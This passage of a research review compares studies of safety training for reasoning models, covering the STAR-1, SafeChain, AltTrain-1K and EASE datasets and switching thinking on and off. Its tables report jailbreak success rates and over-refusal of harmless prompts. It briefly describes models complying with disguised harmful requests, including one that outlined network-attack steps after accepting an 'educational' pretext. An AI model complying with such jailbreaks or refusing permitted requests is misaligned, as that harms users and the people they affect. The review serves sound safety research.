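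Their safety filter, which checks both the reasoning and the answer, removed most other risky patterns but not weak vacillation, whose share of the examples rose from 33% before filtering to 66% after. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of 250 examples. Removing all the other risky patterns brought no improvement, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45.0% to 21.0%. All of these sets had passed the safety filter, so this is good evidence that the content of the reasoning affects what a model learns. The test doesn't quite isolate the reasoning, because examples without the hesitation probably also have plainer refusals.

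Removing every risky example would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the team changed the prompt instead, instructing R1 to look for risks first, refuse at once if it found any, ignore fictional framing and begin each refusal with "Sorry". This lowered the attack success rate to between 3% and 7%. But the new prompt amounts to a small specification, and it standardized the answers as well as the reasoning.

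Training on much shorter reasoning worked about as well. In the short version, GPT-4o briefly assessed the request's safety before each refusal. In the template version, it marked whether each of eight fixed harm categories applied, then gave a verdict. The short examples were about 39% as long as the improved ones and the template examples about 44%, but no kind of data was best on all four models. Each average is based on 150 responses, so the difference between 6.7% and 4.0% on the smallest model is only four responses.

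Shortening the examples by about 60% did little harm, so the amount of text can't be the main reason reasoning data works. This matters because an ablation that removes the CoT also trains on less text. However, the no-reasoning examples were only 4% as long as the improved ones, and text length could still have an effect at that extreme.

Zhang and colleagues compared the examples to see why the longer reasoning added so little. All three kinds of example analyse the request, check it against rules or principles and settle on a response. The longer reasoning also considers other interpretations, such as the user just being curious, but these rarely change the decision. Short reasoning can fail too, as in one template response where the model accepted a user's statement that questions about breaching a company network were for education, marked the request as acceptable and outlined the steps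 of an attack.

Unlike the STAR-1 ablation, this study measured over-refusal, using 150 harmless XSTest questions. The four models refused 5.3% to 10.7% of them after training with the improved reasoning, 2.7% to 12.0% with short reasoning, 6.0% to 14.7% with templates, and 2.0% to 10.0% with no reasoning. Three of the four models refused less often with no reasoning than with the improved reasoning, so reasoning did not clearly reduce over-refusal here. All these rates probably understate over-refusal, because the 100 harmless training prompts came from the same benchmark. The released 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model refused 34.0% of the same questions.

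Training on even shorter reasoning can produce refusals. The DirectRefusal dataset, from *Safety Tax* (2025), uses the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", as the reasoning in all 1,000 examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this dataset a "reasoning-free" baseline. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal took about 10 minutes, compared with nearly 15 for SafeChain, a dataset with long safety reasoning from R1.

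In one comparison, a model trained on longer safety reasoning did worse than one trained on a short primer when the harm was harder to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful aims that they had to piece together from fragments of a long text. It compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on STAR-1 with the same base model trained by SafePATH, which teaches only a short safety primer and mixes in harmless data, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). Both models were safe on every directly stated request. When they had to infer the aim, 45% of the STAR-1 model's responses were unsafe, against 18% for SafePATH. The two methods differ in more than the length of the reasoning, but the STAR-1 model's practice in citing policies on explicit requests clearly did not carry over well to implicit ones.

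### Changing the order of the reasoning

If one sentence can be enough, safety may depend on where the model decides to refuse. In, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*. They found that reasoning models recognize harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to classify them, but still fulfil them. Training on mathematics and code has taught these models to restate a problem and then solve it, with no step for deciding whether they should. Prompting them to check for harm first didn't fix this. When asked for a sexist email about a colleague, one 3-billion-parameter model wrote that it would be unethical, then drafted the email because the user had requested it.

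Their dataset, AltTrain-1K, adds the missing step. It has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from SafeChain, and each CoT has three parts. The first is a sentence from R1's reasoning that restates the request. The second is a sentence from GPT-4o that judges whether the request is harmful and gives a reason. If the request is harmful, the third part is a fixed sentence saying that no further consideration is necessary. If it is harmless, the third part is the rest of R1's reasoning, followed by the answer.

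For harmful prompts, AltTrain-1K's training text ends with the CoT and includes no refusal. The SFT loss for these prompts therefore keeps $-\log p(c \mid x)$ and drops $-\log p(y \mid x, c)$, and the model must produce the refusal itself after reaching a verdict in its CoT. STAR-1's ablation does the opposite, training on answers only, so its loss has no CoT term.

The next table shows the average share of harmful responses across six tests, including PAIR and other jailbreaks. The over-refusal rate on XSTest is in brackets.

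| Reasoning model | STAR-1 | DirectRefusal | AltTrain-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 18.8% (64.0%) | 7.5% (72.4%) | 4.5% (69.6%) |
| Qwen 7B | 21.3% (30.0%) | 6.8% (29.2%) | 14.3% (31.6%) |
| Llama 8B | 17.6% (21.2%) | 10.6% (18.8%) | 4.8% (14.0%) |
| Qwen 14B | 19.1% (10.4%) | 11.5% (14.8%) | 6.4% (20.8%) |
| Qwen 32B | 22.6% (9.6%) | 6.7% (15.6%) | 3.7% (11.2%) |

DirectRefusal's fixed sentence led to fewer harmful responses than STAR-1's policy reasoning at every model size. On over-refusal, it did slightly better on two models and worse on the other three. It also reduced the general ability of the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score on a coding test fell from 77.4% to 31.1% but stayed at 77.4% with STAR-1. The 32-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics and coding barely changed.

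This comparison uses whole datasets with different prompts and answers, so it can't show what the policy reasoning contributes. It is still suggestive alongside the Tsinghua result, in which an empty reasoning section before a refusal did not make the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model safer, but a one-sentence refusal there made it much safer. Both this comparison and the Tsinghua result make sense if a reasoning model has to learn to refuse during its thinking and the argument leading up to the refusal matters less.

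In and colleagues also removed each part of their CoT in turn.

| Version | Harmful responses, Qwen 7B | Harmful responses, Llama 8B | Over-refusal, Qwen 7B | Over-refusal, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 82.2% | 83.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Full AltTrain-1K | 14.3% | 4.8% | 31.6% | 14.0% |
| Without restating the request | 1.7% | 1.6% | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| Without judging its harm | 31.5% | 15.6% | 18.8% | 19.8% |
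| Without the closing step | 8.5% | 4.1% | 45.2% | 18.0% |

Removing the judgement of harm made the models less safe, but removing any other step did not, so the figures support only part of their conclusion that every step is essential. Even without that judgement, the models kept 75% and 86% of their safety gain, perhaps because the fixed closing sentence still signalled a refusal. Leaving out the restatement made both models safer without raising over-refusal. The restatement was meant to preserve general reasoning, but without it the average score on mathematics and coding fell by 3.5 points for the Llama model and rose by 1 point for the Qwen model.

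The short structure also reduced harmful responses in conversations that begin innocently and gradually escalate. There, 15% of the AltTrain-1K models' responses were harmful, compared with 22.5% for STAR-1 and 52.5% without safety training.

### Reasoning only about suspicious requests

STAR-1's results suggested that reasoning is most useful for disguised requests. *EASE*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, builds a training method around that idea for small instruction-tuned models. These models often run on phones and other devices where long responses strain limited computing resources.

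In the first of the method's two stages, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reads the relevant policy and writes CoTs for 10,000 of the prompts the STAR-1 team had collected, and the small model learns to reproduce them. After this stage, the small model reasons about nearly everything, including harmless questions. For the second stage, Shi and colleagues ran the original small model on 10,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak's training data to find its failures. They trained with reasoning on 1,500 of these failures, and with direct answers on 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones. The model learns from this mixture when to reason.

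Their comparison includes a version trained on refusals without reasoning and one trained to reason about every request. These are the attack success rates on WildJailbreak:

| Instruction-tuned model | Before training | Answers only | Reasoning about everything | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
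| Llama, 3 billion | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

Training on answers alone kept 63%, 79% and 92% of the reduction achieved by training with reasoning about everything. This conflicts with STAR-1, where instruction-tuned models did better without reasoning. It also counts against format as a complete explanation, because the models tested here don't normally think before they answer either.

Both studies tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and used a version of Llama Guard as the judge. When the training data included reasoning, 10.4% of the model's WildJailbreak responses were unsafe in the STAR-1 study and 11.7% in the other study. When it contained only answers, the rates were 7.2% and 23.3%, so the studies mainly disagree about how well training on bare refusals works. This might be because the STAR-1 answers had passed a much stricter filter, or because the training sets differed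 tenfold in size. The STAR-1 model may also have refused more requests of every kind, but neither study tested these models for over-refusal.

The ablation of the second stage gives the most useful evidence on how much reasoning a model needs. Without that stage, the model reasoned about everything. Its attack success rate was 6.5%, and it used an average of 272 tokens (words or parts of words) per response on a test of everyday common sense. With the second stage, the model reasoned only where it needed to, which cut the average to 31 tokens, and the attack success rate was only slightly higher, at 6.9%. The rate rose to 10.2% when Shi and colleagues picked the reasoning examples at random instead of from the model's failures.

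The finished models reasoned about roughly 80% of WildJailbreak prompts, under 5% of StrongREJECT's plain prompts and none of the general test questions. The second training stage used prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, which gives the models an advantage on that test. On a separate set of 1,405 jailbreaks from the internet, EASE did slightly better than reasoning about every prompt on two models and slightly worse on the third.

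### Reasoning compared with preference training

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) report the outcome missing from both STAR-1's ablation and EASE. They fine-tuned base models, which have had no training in following instructions, on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. One version learned to give plain answers, and another learned to write reasoning that justified the safety decision before each answer. A third was trained without any reasoning, using ORPO, a form of preference training that uses pairs of responses to make the better one more likely than the worse one.

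| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Plain SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Plain SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
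| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Plain SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Removing the reasoning has its clearest effect on harmless requests. Over-refusal was higher under plain SFT than under training with reasoning, by 17 points on Llama, 35 on Gemma and 38 on Qwen3. In the Tsinghua study, data without reasoning did no worse on XSTest, but even that dataset included 100 harmless XSTest questions with full reasoning and answers, which may have prevented the problem. Nguyen and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which may produce different errors on bare refusals than on responses that reason first. Gemma's result, 36.0% under plain SFT and 0.8% with reasoning, would be especially worth checking with another judge.

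On harmful requests, the pattern is almost the opposite of STAR-1's. Plain SFT achieved 53%, 64% and 89% of the reasoning version's gain on StrongREJECT, in table order, but 75%, 73% and 109% on WildJailbreak. Reasoning made a clear difference on WildJailbreak only for Gemma. But the StrongREJECT test here spreads its 420 prompts over both direct questions and six simple jailbreaks, such as removing the vowels or asking for a role-play. Reasoning may help more against these simple jailbreaks than against WildJailbreak's mixtures of tactics, at least in models that learned to reason about safety from so few examples.

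ORPO used no reasoning and had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, although its lead over the reasoning version on StrongREJECT was negligible for Qwen3. A model can therefore become hard to jailbreak without learning to deliberate. On over-refusal, ORPO did somewhat better than the reasoning version for Llama but worse for the other models, by a wide margin for Gemma.

It is unclear how much of ORPO's advantage comes from the method, because Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different dataset. ORPO needs a good and a bad response for each prompt, so they used a set of 11,179 prompts built that way. They left combining preference training with reasoning for future work, so it is unknown whether the two would add to each other's gains or substitute for each other.

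## Turning thinking off, down or up when the model answers

STAR-1 and the other datasets change what a model learns from. Researchers can also leave the trained model as it is and change how much it thinks before it answers. This needs no further training, but it can't show whether the reasoning in the training data mattered, because a model that stays safe with thinking turned off could still have learned to be safe from that reasoning.

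With thinking on, a model's chance of giving an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is an average over all the CoTs *c* it might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

With thinking off, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty CoT. SFT on full reasoning has no examples with an empty CoT, so it never trains this behaviour directly. Any safety the model shows with thinking off has carried over from the examples with reasoning or from an earlier stage of training.

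The experiments below don't include a score for the same model before safety training, so they show changes in percentage points rather than the share of the training gain that the model keeps.

### Three decoding strategies on the R1 models

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, controlled the thinking of six models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They compared three strategies with default thinking:

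- ZeroThink inserts an empty thinking section, so the model starts directly on its answer.
- LessThink fills the section with one fixed sentence, which says that the model can answer without thinking much, and then closes it.
- MoreThink deletes the marker whenever the model tries to end its thinking, and may add the word "Wait". It stops after ten deletions or 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

The table gives safety rates on 310 StrongREJECT prompts, followed by those on 250 disguised requests from WildJailbreak.

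| R1 model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2% / 48.8% | 95.2% / 92.8% | 71.2% / 68.4% | 31.0% / 61.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4% / 49.6% | 99.7% / 89.2% | 94.2% / 64.0% | 42.2% / 52.0% |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% / 48.8% | 99.7% / 96.8% | 98.1% / 70.8% | 61.3% / 52.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8% / 54.8% | 99.7% / 97.6% | 99.4% / 81.2% | 73.2% / 57.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5% / 57.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 92.4% | 76.4% / 58.8% |
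| Llama 70B | 55.3% / 67.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 94.8% | 86.9% / 73.6% |

All three strategies beat default thinking on every model, and ZeroThink was best or tied for best throughout. MoreThink's advantage over default thinking is uncertain on the disguised requests, though. Four of its six gains are between 1.6 and 3.2 points, or four to eight responses. Jiang and colleagues also sampled five responses to each of 50 disguised requests and checked how often all five were safe. On that stricter measure, MoreThink did no better than default thinking on three of the six models.

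Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong "instinct" for safety. On this account, thinking gives a model the chance to write unsafe thoughts that lead to unsafe answers, and ZeroThink removes that chance. For MoreThink, they hypothesize instead that a long context helps the model reflect on and correct its reasoning. The two explanations are compatible if a moderate amount of thinking is the most dangerous, but the experiment only measures outcomes and can't confirm either mechanism.

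Part of ZeroThink's advantage may come from how the responses were judged. Jiang and colleagues had Llama Guard assess the reasoning and the answer together, so a response could count as unsafe because of its CoT even when the answer was a refusal. ZeroThink responses have no CoT to judge. The researchers also judged the two parts separately for responses from the R1 family. On StrongREJECT, 22.4% of responses had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer, and 36.5% had an unsafe answer. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 8.1% and 43.0%. With ZeroThink, no model had more than 4.8% unsafe responses on StrongREJECT or 10.8% on WildJailbreak, so most of the improvement must come from safer answers.

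A more serious gap is that every test prompt was harmful, so a high score could reflect either a good instinct for danger or indiscriminate refusal. LessThink gives a small reason to doubt that the inserted text simply pushes the models towards refusal, since safety rates rose even though its inserted sentence favours answering. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing harmless prompts.

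The size of the effect also depends on the model. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) tested the same strategies on R1-Onevision, a reasoning model for images and text. Under text jailbreaks, the average attack success rate fell from 69.1% to 62.0% with ZeroThink, which uses no thought, and to 57.8% with LessThink, which uses a short one. The model was still far from safe with either strategy.

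The R1 models were not trained to reason about safety, which limits how far these results apply to deliberative alignment. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained on harmless reasoning problems can reason their way out of refusing, and that adding a small number of STAR-1 examples to the training data largely fixes this. Turning off thinking in an R1 model therefore removes reasoning that was never trained to check for harm. In a model trained by deliberative alignment, it would remove the reasoning in which the model learned to apply the rules, so the effect could well be the opposite of that in R1 models.

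### Models with a built-in switch

ZeroThink may also put an R1 model in an unfamiliar situation, a problem that Qwen3's built-in non-thinking mode avoids. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers fine-tuned the largest models on examples of both thinking and non-thinking modes. The smaller models learned both modes through fine-tuning and distillation, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026).

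In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used this switch on four sizes of Qwen3 and had a judge label the final answers separately from the reasoning. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The increase at 8 billion narrowly missed statistical significance. When unsafe reasoning also counted as a failure, the increases ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points.

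The effect is in the same direction as in the R1 results but far smaller. ZeroThink raised the R1 models' safety rates by 32 to 76 points. The difference may be partly due to the judge and the prompts, and partly because Qwen3 learned to answer both with and without thinking.

*SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but made the 0.6-billion-parameter model and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier. The mid-sized result contradicts Latif and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts, and *SafeRBench* graded how risky and how practicable each answer was instead of labelling it safe or unsafe. Whether thinking helps a mid-sized Qwen3 model may depend on such choices.

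The switch also doesn't turn reasoning off completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the non-thinking mode of such models as a softened form of thinking. A refusal leaves much less room for reasoning within the answer than a mathematics problem does, but comparing the two modes could still understate the effect of reasoning.

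None of these studies shows how thinking affects responses to harmless requests. An example in *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) shows why that matters. A user asks Qwen3-4B for a strategy to buy GameStop stock with leverage, multiplying profits tenfold and ignoring the risks. The model refuses when thinking is off but starts to help when it is on. The paper treats the request as malicious, but many people would call it merely unwise and see the refusal as the mistake.

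### Thinking on and off in four open models

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured how often models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts from FORTRESS about threats to national security and public safety. The harmless prompts came from three sets of requests that tend to provoke needless refusals.

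These harmless prompts are much harder than XSTest's. With thinking on, GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of XSTest's safe questions but 58.1% of the prompts from OR-Bench, one of the three sets. The many XSTest results in earlier ablations may therefore understate over-refusal.

For each prompt, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses with thinking and 32 without. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. In each setting, the researchers labeled a prompt "refusal" if more than 16 of the 32 responses were refusals, and "compliance" otherwise. They then counted how many labels changed when they turned thinking on.

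Between 70% and 97% kept the same label, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The table shows each model's error rates with thinking on and whether thinking raised or lowered them.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Effect of turning thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | More compliance |
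| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | More refusal |

No model improved on both attack success and over-refusal. Qwen3, Olmo and Phi answered more harmless prompts but also more harmful ones, while GPT-OSS refused more of both. Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly trades one error for the other.

Counting label changes can miss large shifts in the refusal rate and pick up small ones. A prompt that goes from 2 refusals in 32 to 15 keeps its label, while one that goes from 16 to 17 changes it. Ri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, once counting every change in the refusal rate and once using the average size of the change. The pattern held, although Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

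A model can also get better at telling harmful from harmless requests without improving on both error rates. Suppose thinking led a model to refuse 20 more of every 100 harmful prompts and only 2 more of every 100 harmless ones. That would be a good trade-off for most purposes, but it would fail this test. And a model like Qwen3-8B complies with nearly everything, so thinking has little room to reduce its refusals of harmless prompts.

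Varying the length of the thinking gave similar results. Ri and colleagues cut each CoT to between 20% and 80% of its natural length and then made the model answer. In other runs they extended the thinking by blocking the marker that ends it, much as MoreThink does. Longer thinking made GPT-OSS refuse more of both kinds of prompt and tended to make the other models comply more. Extending the thinking past its natural stopping point changed little. This small effect is consistent with MoreThink's weak results on WildJailbreak, the source of most of these harmful prompts, and with OpenAI's finding that more reasoning did not reliably protect o1-preview and o1-mini on StrongREJECT questions.

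### The model with deliberative training

GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest case of deliberative alignment among the four models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company used the method to teach the models to refuse a wide range of content, resist jailbreaks and prioritize developers' instructions over users'. GPT-OSS-20B is also the only one of the four that thinking made more cautious. One would expect this if deliberative alignment had trained the model to use its CoT to look for reasons to refuse.

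Microsoft made Phi-4-Reasoning's safety examples by context distillation from detailed guidelines, much as OpenAI did in its SFT stage. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the trained model tends to repeat versions of these guidelines in its thinking. Yet thinking made the model more compliant, as it did Qwen3 and Olmo. Learning to repeat guidelines therefore doesn't guarantee that thinking will make a model more cautious.

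Phi-4-Reasoning had no RL stage, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with RL techniques similar to those it used for o3. RL could explain why the two models' results change in opposite directions, but so could differences in their rules, data and architecture.

GPT-OSS's behaviour without thinking is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI trained it to reason at low, medium and high levels but not to skip reasoning. Qwen3-8B was trained to answer after an empty thinking section, but for GPT-OSS this may be as unfamiliar an input as it is for an R1 model. Comparing GPT-OSS's low and high levels would avoid this problem, though it would measure a smaller change in reasoning.

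### Predicting the outcome from the first token

If thinking changes so few outcomes, the model may be close to a decision before it starts thinking. To test this, Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probe's input was the model's hidden representation at the first token of the thinking section, which is a list of numbers the model computes from everything it has read up to that point.

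Ri and colleagues tested the probe only on examples that were not in its training data. They report its accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. For yes-or-no predictions, the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliances was 76% to 88%.

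The identity of the first token can't explain this success, since a probe given only that information was at or near chance on three models and reached 0.60 on GPT-OSS. Probes placed along the user's request predicted the outcome poorly until the last few positions, where their accuracy rose sharply. The model seems to start leaning toward an outcome once it has read the whole request, just before it begins to think.

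### How soon the answer settles

A leaning before the first word could still change during the thinking. Ri and colleagues sampled eight CoTs for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they sampled eight final answers. If $q_{m,B}$ is the share of refusals among the eight answers that follow CoT $m$ cut at length $B$, the continuation variance is

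$$\text{continuation variance}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,4\,q_{m,B}\,(1 - q_{m,B})\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. In a smaller example with four CoTs, the answers might include 8, 8, 7 and 0 refusals out of eight, giving shares of 1, 1, 0.875 and 0. Only the third CoT has a nonzero term, 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.4375, so the average is about 0.11. If every answer were a coin toss, the expected value would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

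All four models were below 0.2 after 20% of the thinking, and the value fell further as the CoTs grew longer. For reference, 0.2 is roughly the value when 95% of the answers from every cut agree. Ri and colleagues describe the rest of the thinking as completing a course that the opening has set.

The measure leaves out two ways in which reasoning could matter. In the small example, three CoTs lead mostly or entirely to refusal and one leads to compliance, although all four respond to the same prompt. The difference must come from what the model happened to write in each CoT, but the continuation variance excludes it because it only compares answers that follow the same text. The measure also leaves out reasoning in the first fifth of the CoT, which can be substantial when the CoT is long.

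The variance could also be zero at two different lengths even if the model's answer changed between them. For example, a model might comply eight times out of eight after 20% of its thinking and refuse eight times out of eight at the end. Error rates at different lengths are a better check for such changes. With more thinking, attack success and over-refusal moved in opposite directions, as they had when Ri and colleagues turned thinking on.

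### Whether an early signal makes the reasoning redundant

Ri and colleagues argue that thinking in these models is largely rationalization after the fact. The probe can't establish the stronger claim that the reasoning has no effect.

A plain request for help with a bombing needs no deliberation, so a probe would predict the refusal correctly even if reasoning were vital on harder cases. Ri and colleagues acknowledge this and left out standard benchmarks on which the safer models make few mistakes. But many prompts in a difficult benchmark may still be clear to the model. Ri and colleagues also cite studies of ordinary reasoning problems in which researchers could read the answer early for easy questions but much less well for hard ones.

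*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) covers a related task, in which models judge other models' responses. On safety items, judges with and without thinking were both right 81.5% of the time and both wrong 9.6% of the time. Only the thinking judge was right on 6.2% of items, and only the non-thinking judge on 2.7%. Thinking therefore made no difference to accuracy on about nine items in ten, but it produced a net gain of 3.5 points overall. The safety probe was wrong on 12% to 24% of cases, which leaves room for a similar effect. A sharper test would check whether thinking mostly changes the outcome on prompts where the probe was unsure.

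An early signal that predicts a model's answer also doesn't rule out a large effect of reasoning on that answer. If certain prompts reliably lead a model into a certain line of reasoning, a probe can learn that link and predict the result, even when the answer depends on every step in between. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 suggests that this happens. In a supplementary test by Ri and colleagues, this model's representations of future refusals and future compliances were already well separated at the first token. Yet in the SafeChain experiment, removing its reasoning raised its safety rate on StrongREJECT from 46.6% to 99.7%, though the two studies used different prompts and judges.

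Ri and colleagues also tested more directly whether the CoT affects the answer. On 500 prompts, they had three other language models label each sentence of the CoT as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of the CoTs switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from the point before it and 100 from the point after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, and about three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome, either refusal or compliance.

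Most apparent second thoughts in these CoTs had no significant effect on the answers, so reasoning that changes the outcome appears to be rare in these models. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time. With 100 answers on each side, the test would miss many moderate shifts, such as one from 50% to 60% refusals.

The early signal might come from reasoning in the training data. In SFT, a model can more easily reproduce a CoT that soon concludes "this request breaks the rules" if it has already detected the harm, so training on reasoning could teach it to recognize harmful requests at once. But fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, as in STAR-1, weakened the early signal and lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11, which counts against this explanation. It is unclear whether training on a model's own reasoning,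 as in OpenAI's method, would have the same effect.

To separate what a model absorbs in training from what it works out when it answers, researchers would need to vary both:

| Safety rate | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers alone | A | B |
| Trained on reasoning and answers | C | D |

C − A is the benefit that remains when the model no longer writes its reasoning, and D − C is what writing the reasoning adds. The STAR-1 ablation compares B with D, and turning thinking on and off in a model trained on reasoning compares C with D. Neither experiment measures C − A, which could be large even if D − C were zero. In that case, a user could turn thinking off without reducing safety, but a developer who removed the reasoning from the training data would lose much of the benefit.

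## Withholding or rewriting the safety specification

The STAR-1 dataset contains reasoning that cites a written policy, while SafeChain contains long reasoning that cites none. Wang and colleagues trained the same two R1 models on 1,000 examples from each dataset, and the STAR-1 versions had safety rates 25.2 points higher on average. The two datasets differ in much more than the policy, but researchers cite this comparison more often than any other as evidence that the written specification helps.

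### STAR-1 compared with SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain from 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts, with equal numbers of plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless ones. The 70-billion-parameter R1 model wrote five responses to each prompt without being given a policy. The team kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. The final set has 40,000 examples, of which 55% are harmless requests.

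Training on the whole SafeChain set helps only moderately. The 7-billion-parameter R1 model's safety rate rose from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak. Jiang and colleagues also trained the same model on the same prompts with ordinary answers from GPT-3.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first. That version's safety rates reached 95.2% and 96.8%, though its score on a coding test fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. SafeChain's modest results therefore come from its responses, not its prompts. Part of the gap may come from the judging, which covered any written reasoning as well as the answer.

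To test how much example quality matters, Wang and colleagues trained another version on 1,000 of their own examples that GPT-4o had scored lower. The table gives average safety rates across their four benchmarks.

| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 medium-score examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
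| STAR-1, 1,000 high-score examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |

The same teacher wrote the medium-score examples with access to the policy, and they average 7.7 out of 10. On average, the medium-score set scores 13.4 points higher than the small SafeChain set, and the high-score set scores another 11.9 points higher. Nearly half of STAR-1's advantage over the small SafeChain set is therefore associated with the score filter.

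However, the filter depends on the specification, because one of GPT-4o's three scores measures how well the reasoning uses the policy. To score 10, the reasoning must pick out only the relevant rules and use their specific content. Reasoning that names a policy without explaining it scores at most 5. The high-scoring examples probably cite the rules better, so some of the 11.9 points may be due to the specification.

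Nor can the specification claim all of the other 13.4 points, because the two datasets differ in at least five other ways:

| | SafeChain | STAR-1, medium scores |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the teacher's prompt | None | The policy for the request's category |
| Other instructions to the teacher | None reported | Analyse the proposed answer for compliance, correctness and helpfulness |
| Teacher | R1 70B | Full R1 |
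| Source of the prompts | WildJailbreak | 18 collections |
| Harmless prompts | 55% | None |
| Selection | All five responses safe | Quality score |

A random thousand SafeChain examples contain only about 450 harmful requests, so training on them exposes the model to fewer than half as many refusals as STAR-1 does. The teacher's instructions also differ, though less obviously. Even without the policy, STAR-1's prompt would include an instruction for R1 to check its answer before giving it, and that instruction alone might improve the reasoning.

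Results on the separate benchmarks suggest that these differences matter. The medium-score set beat SafeChain by 16.6 points on StrongREJECT and 36.0 on JailbreakBench's plain requests, but by only 3.0 on WildJailbreak, and it was 2.2 points worse on WildChat. JailbreakBench has just 100 prompts but counts for a quarter of the average. If every prompt counted equally, the average lead would shrink from 13.4 points to about 8.5.

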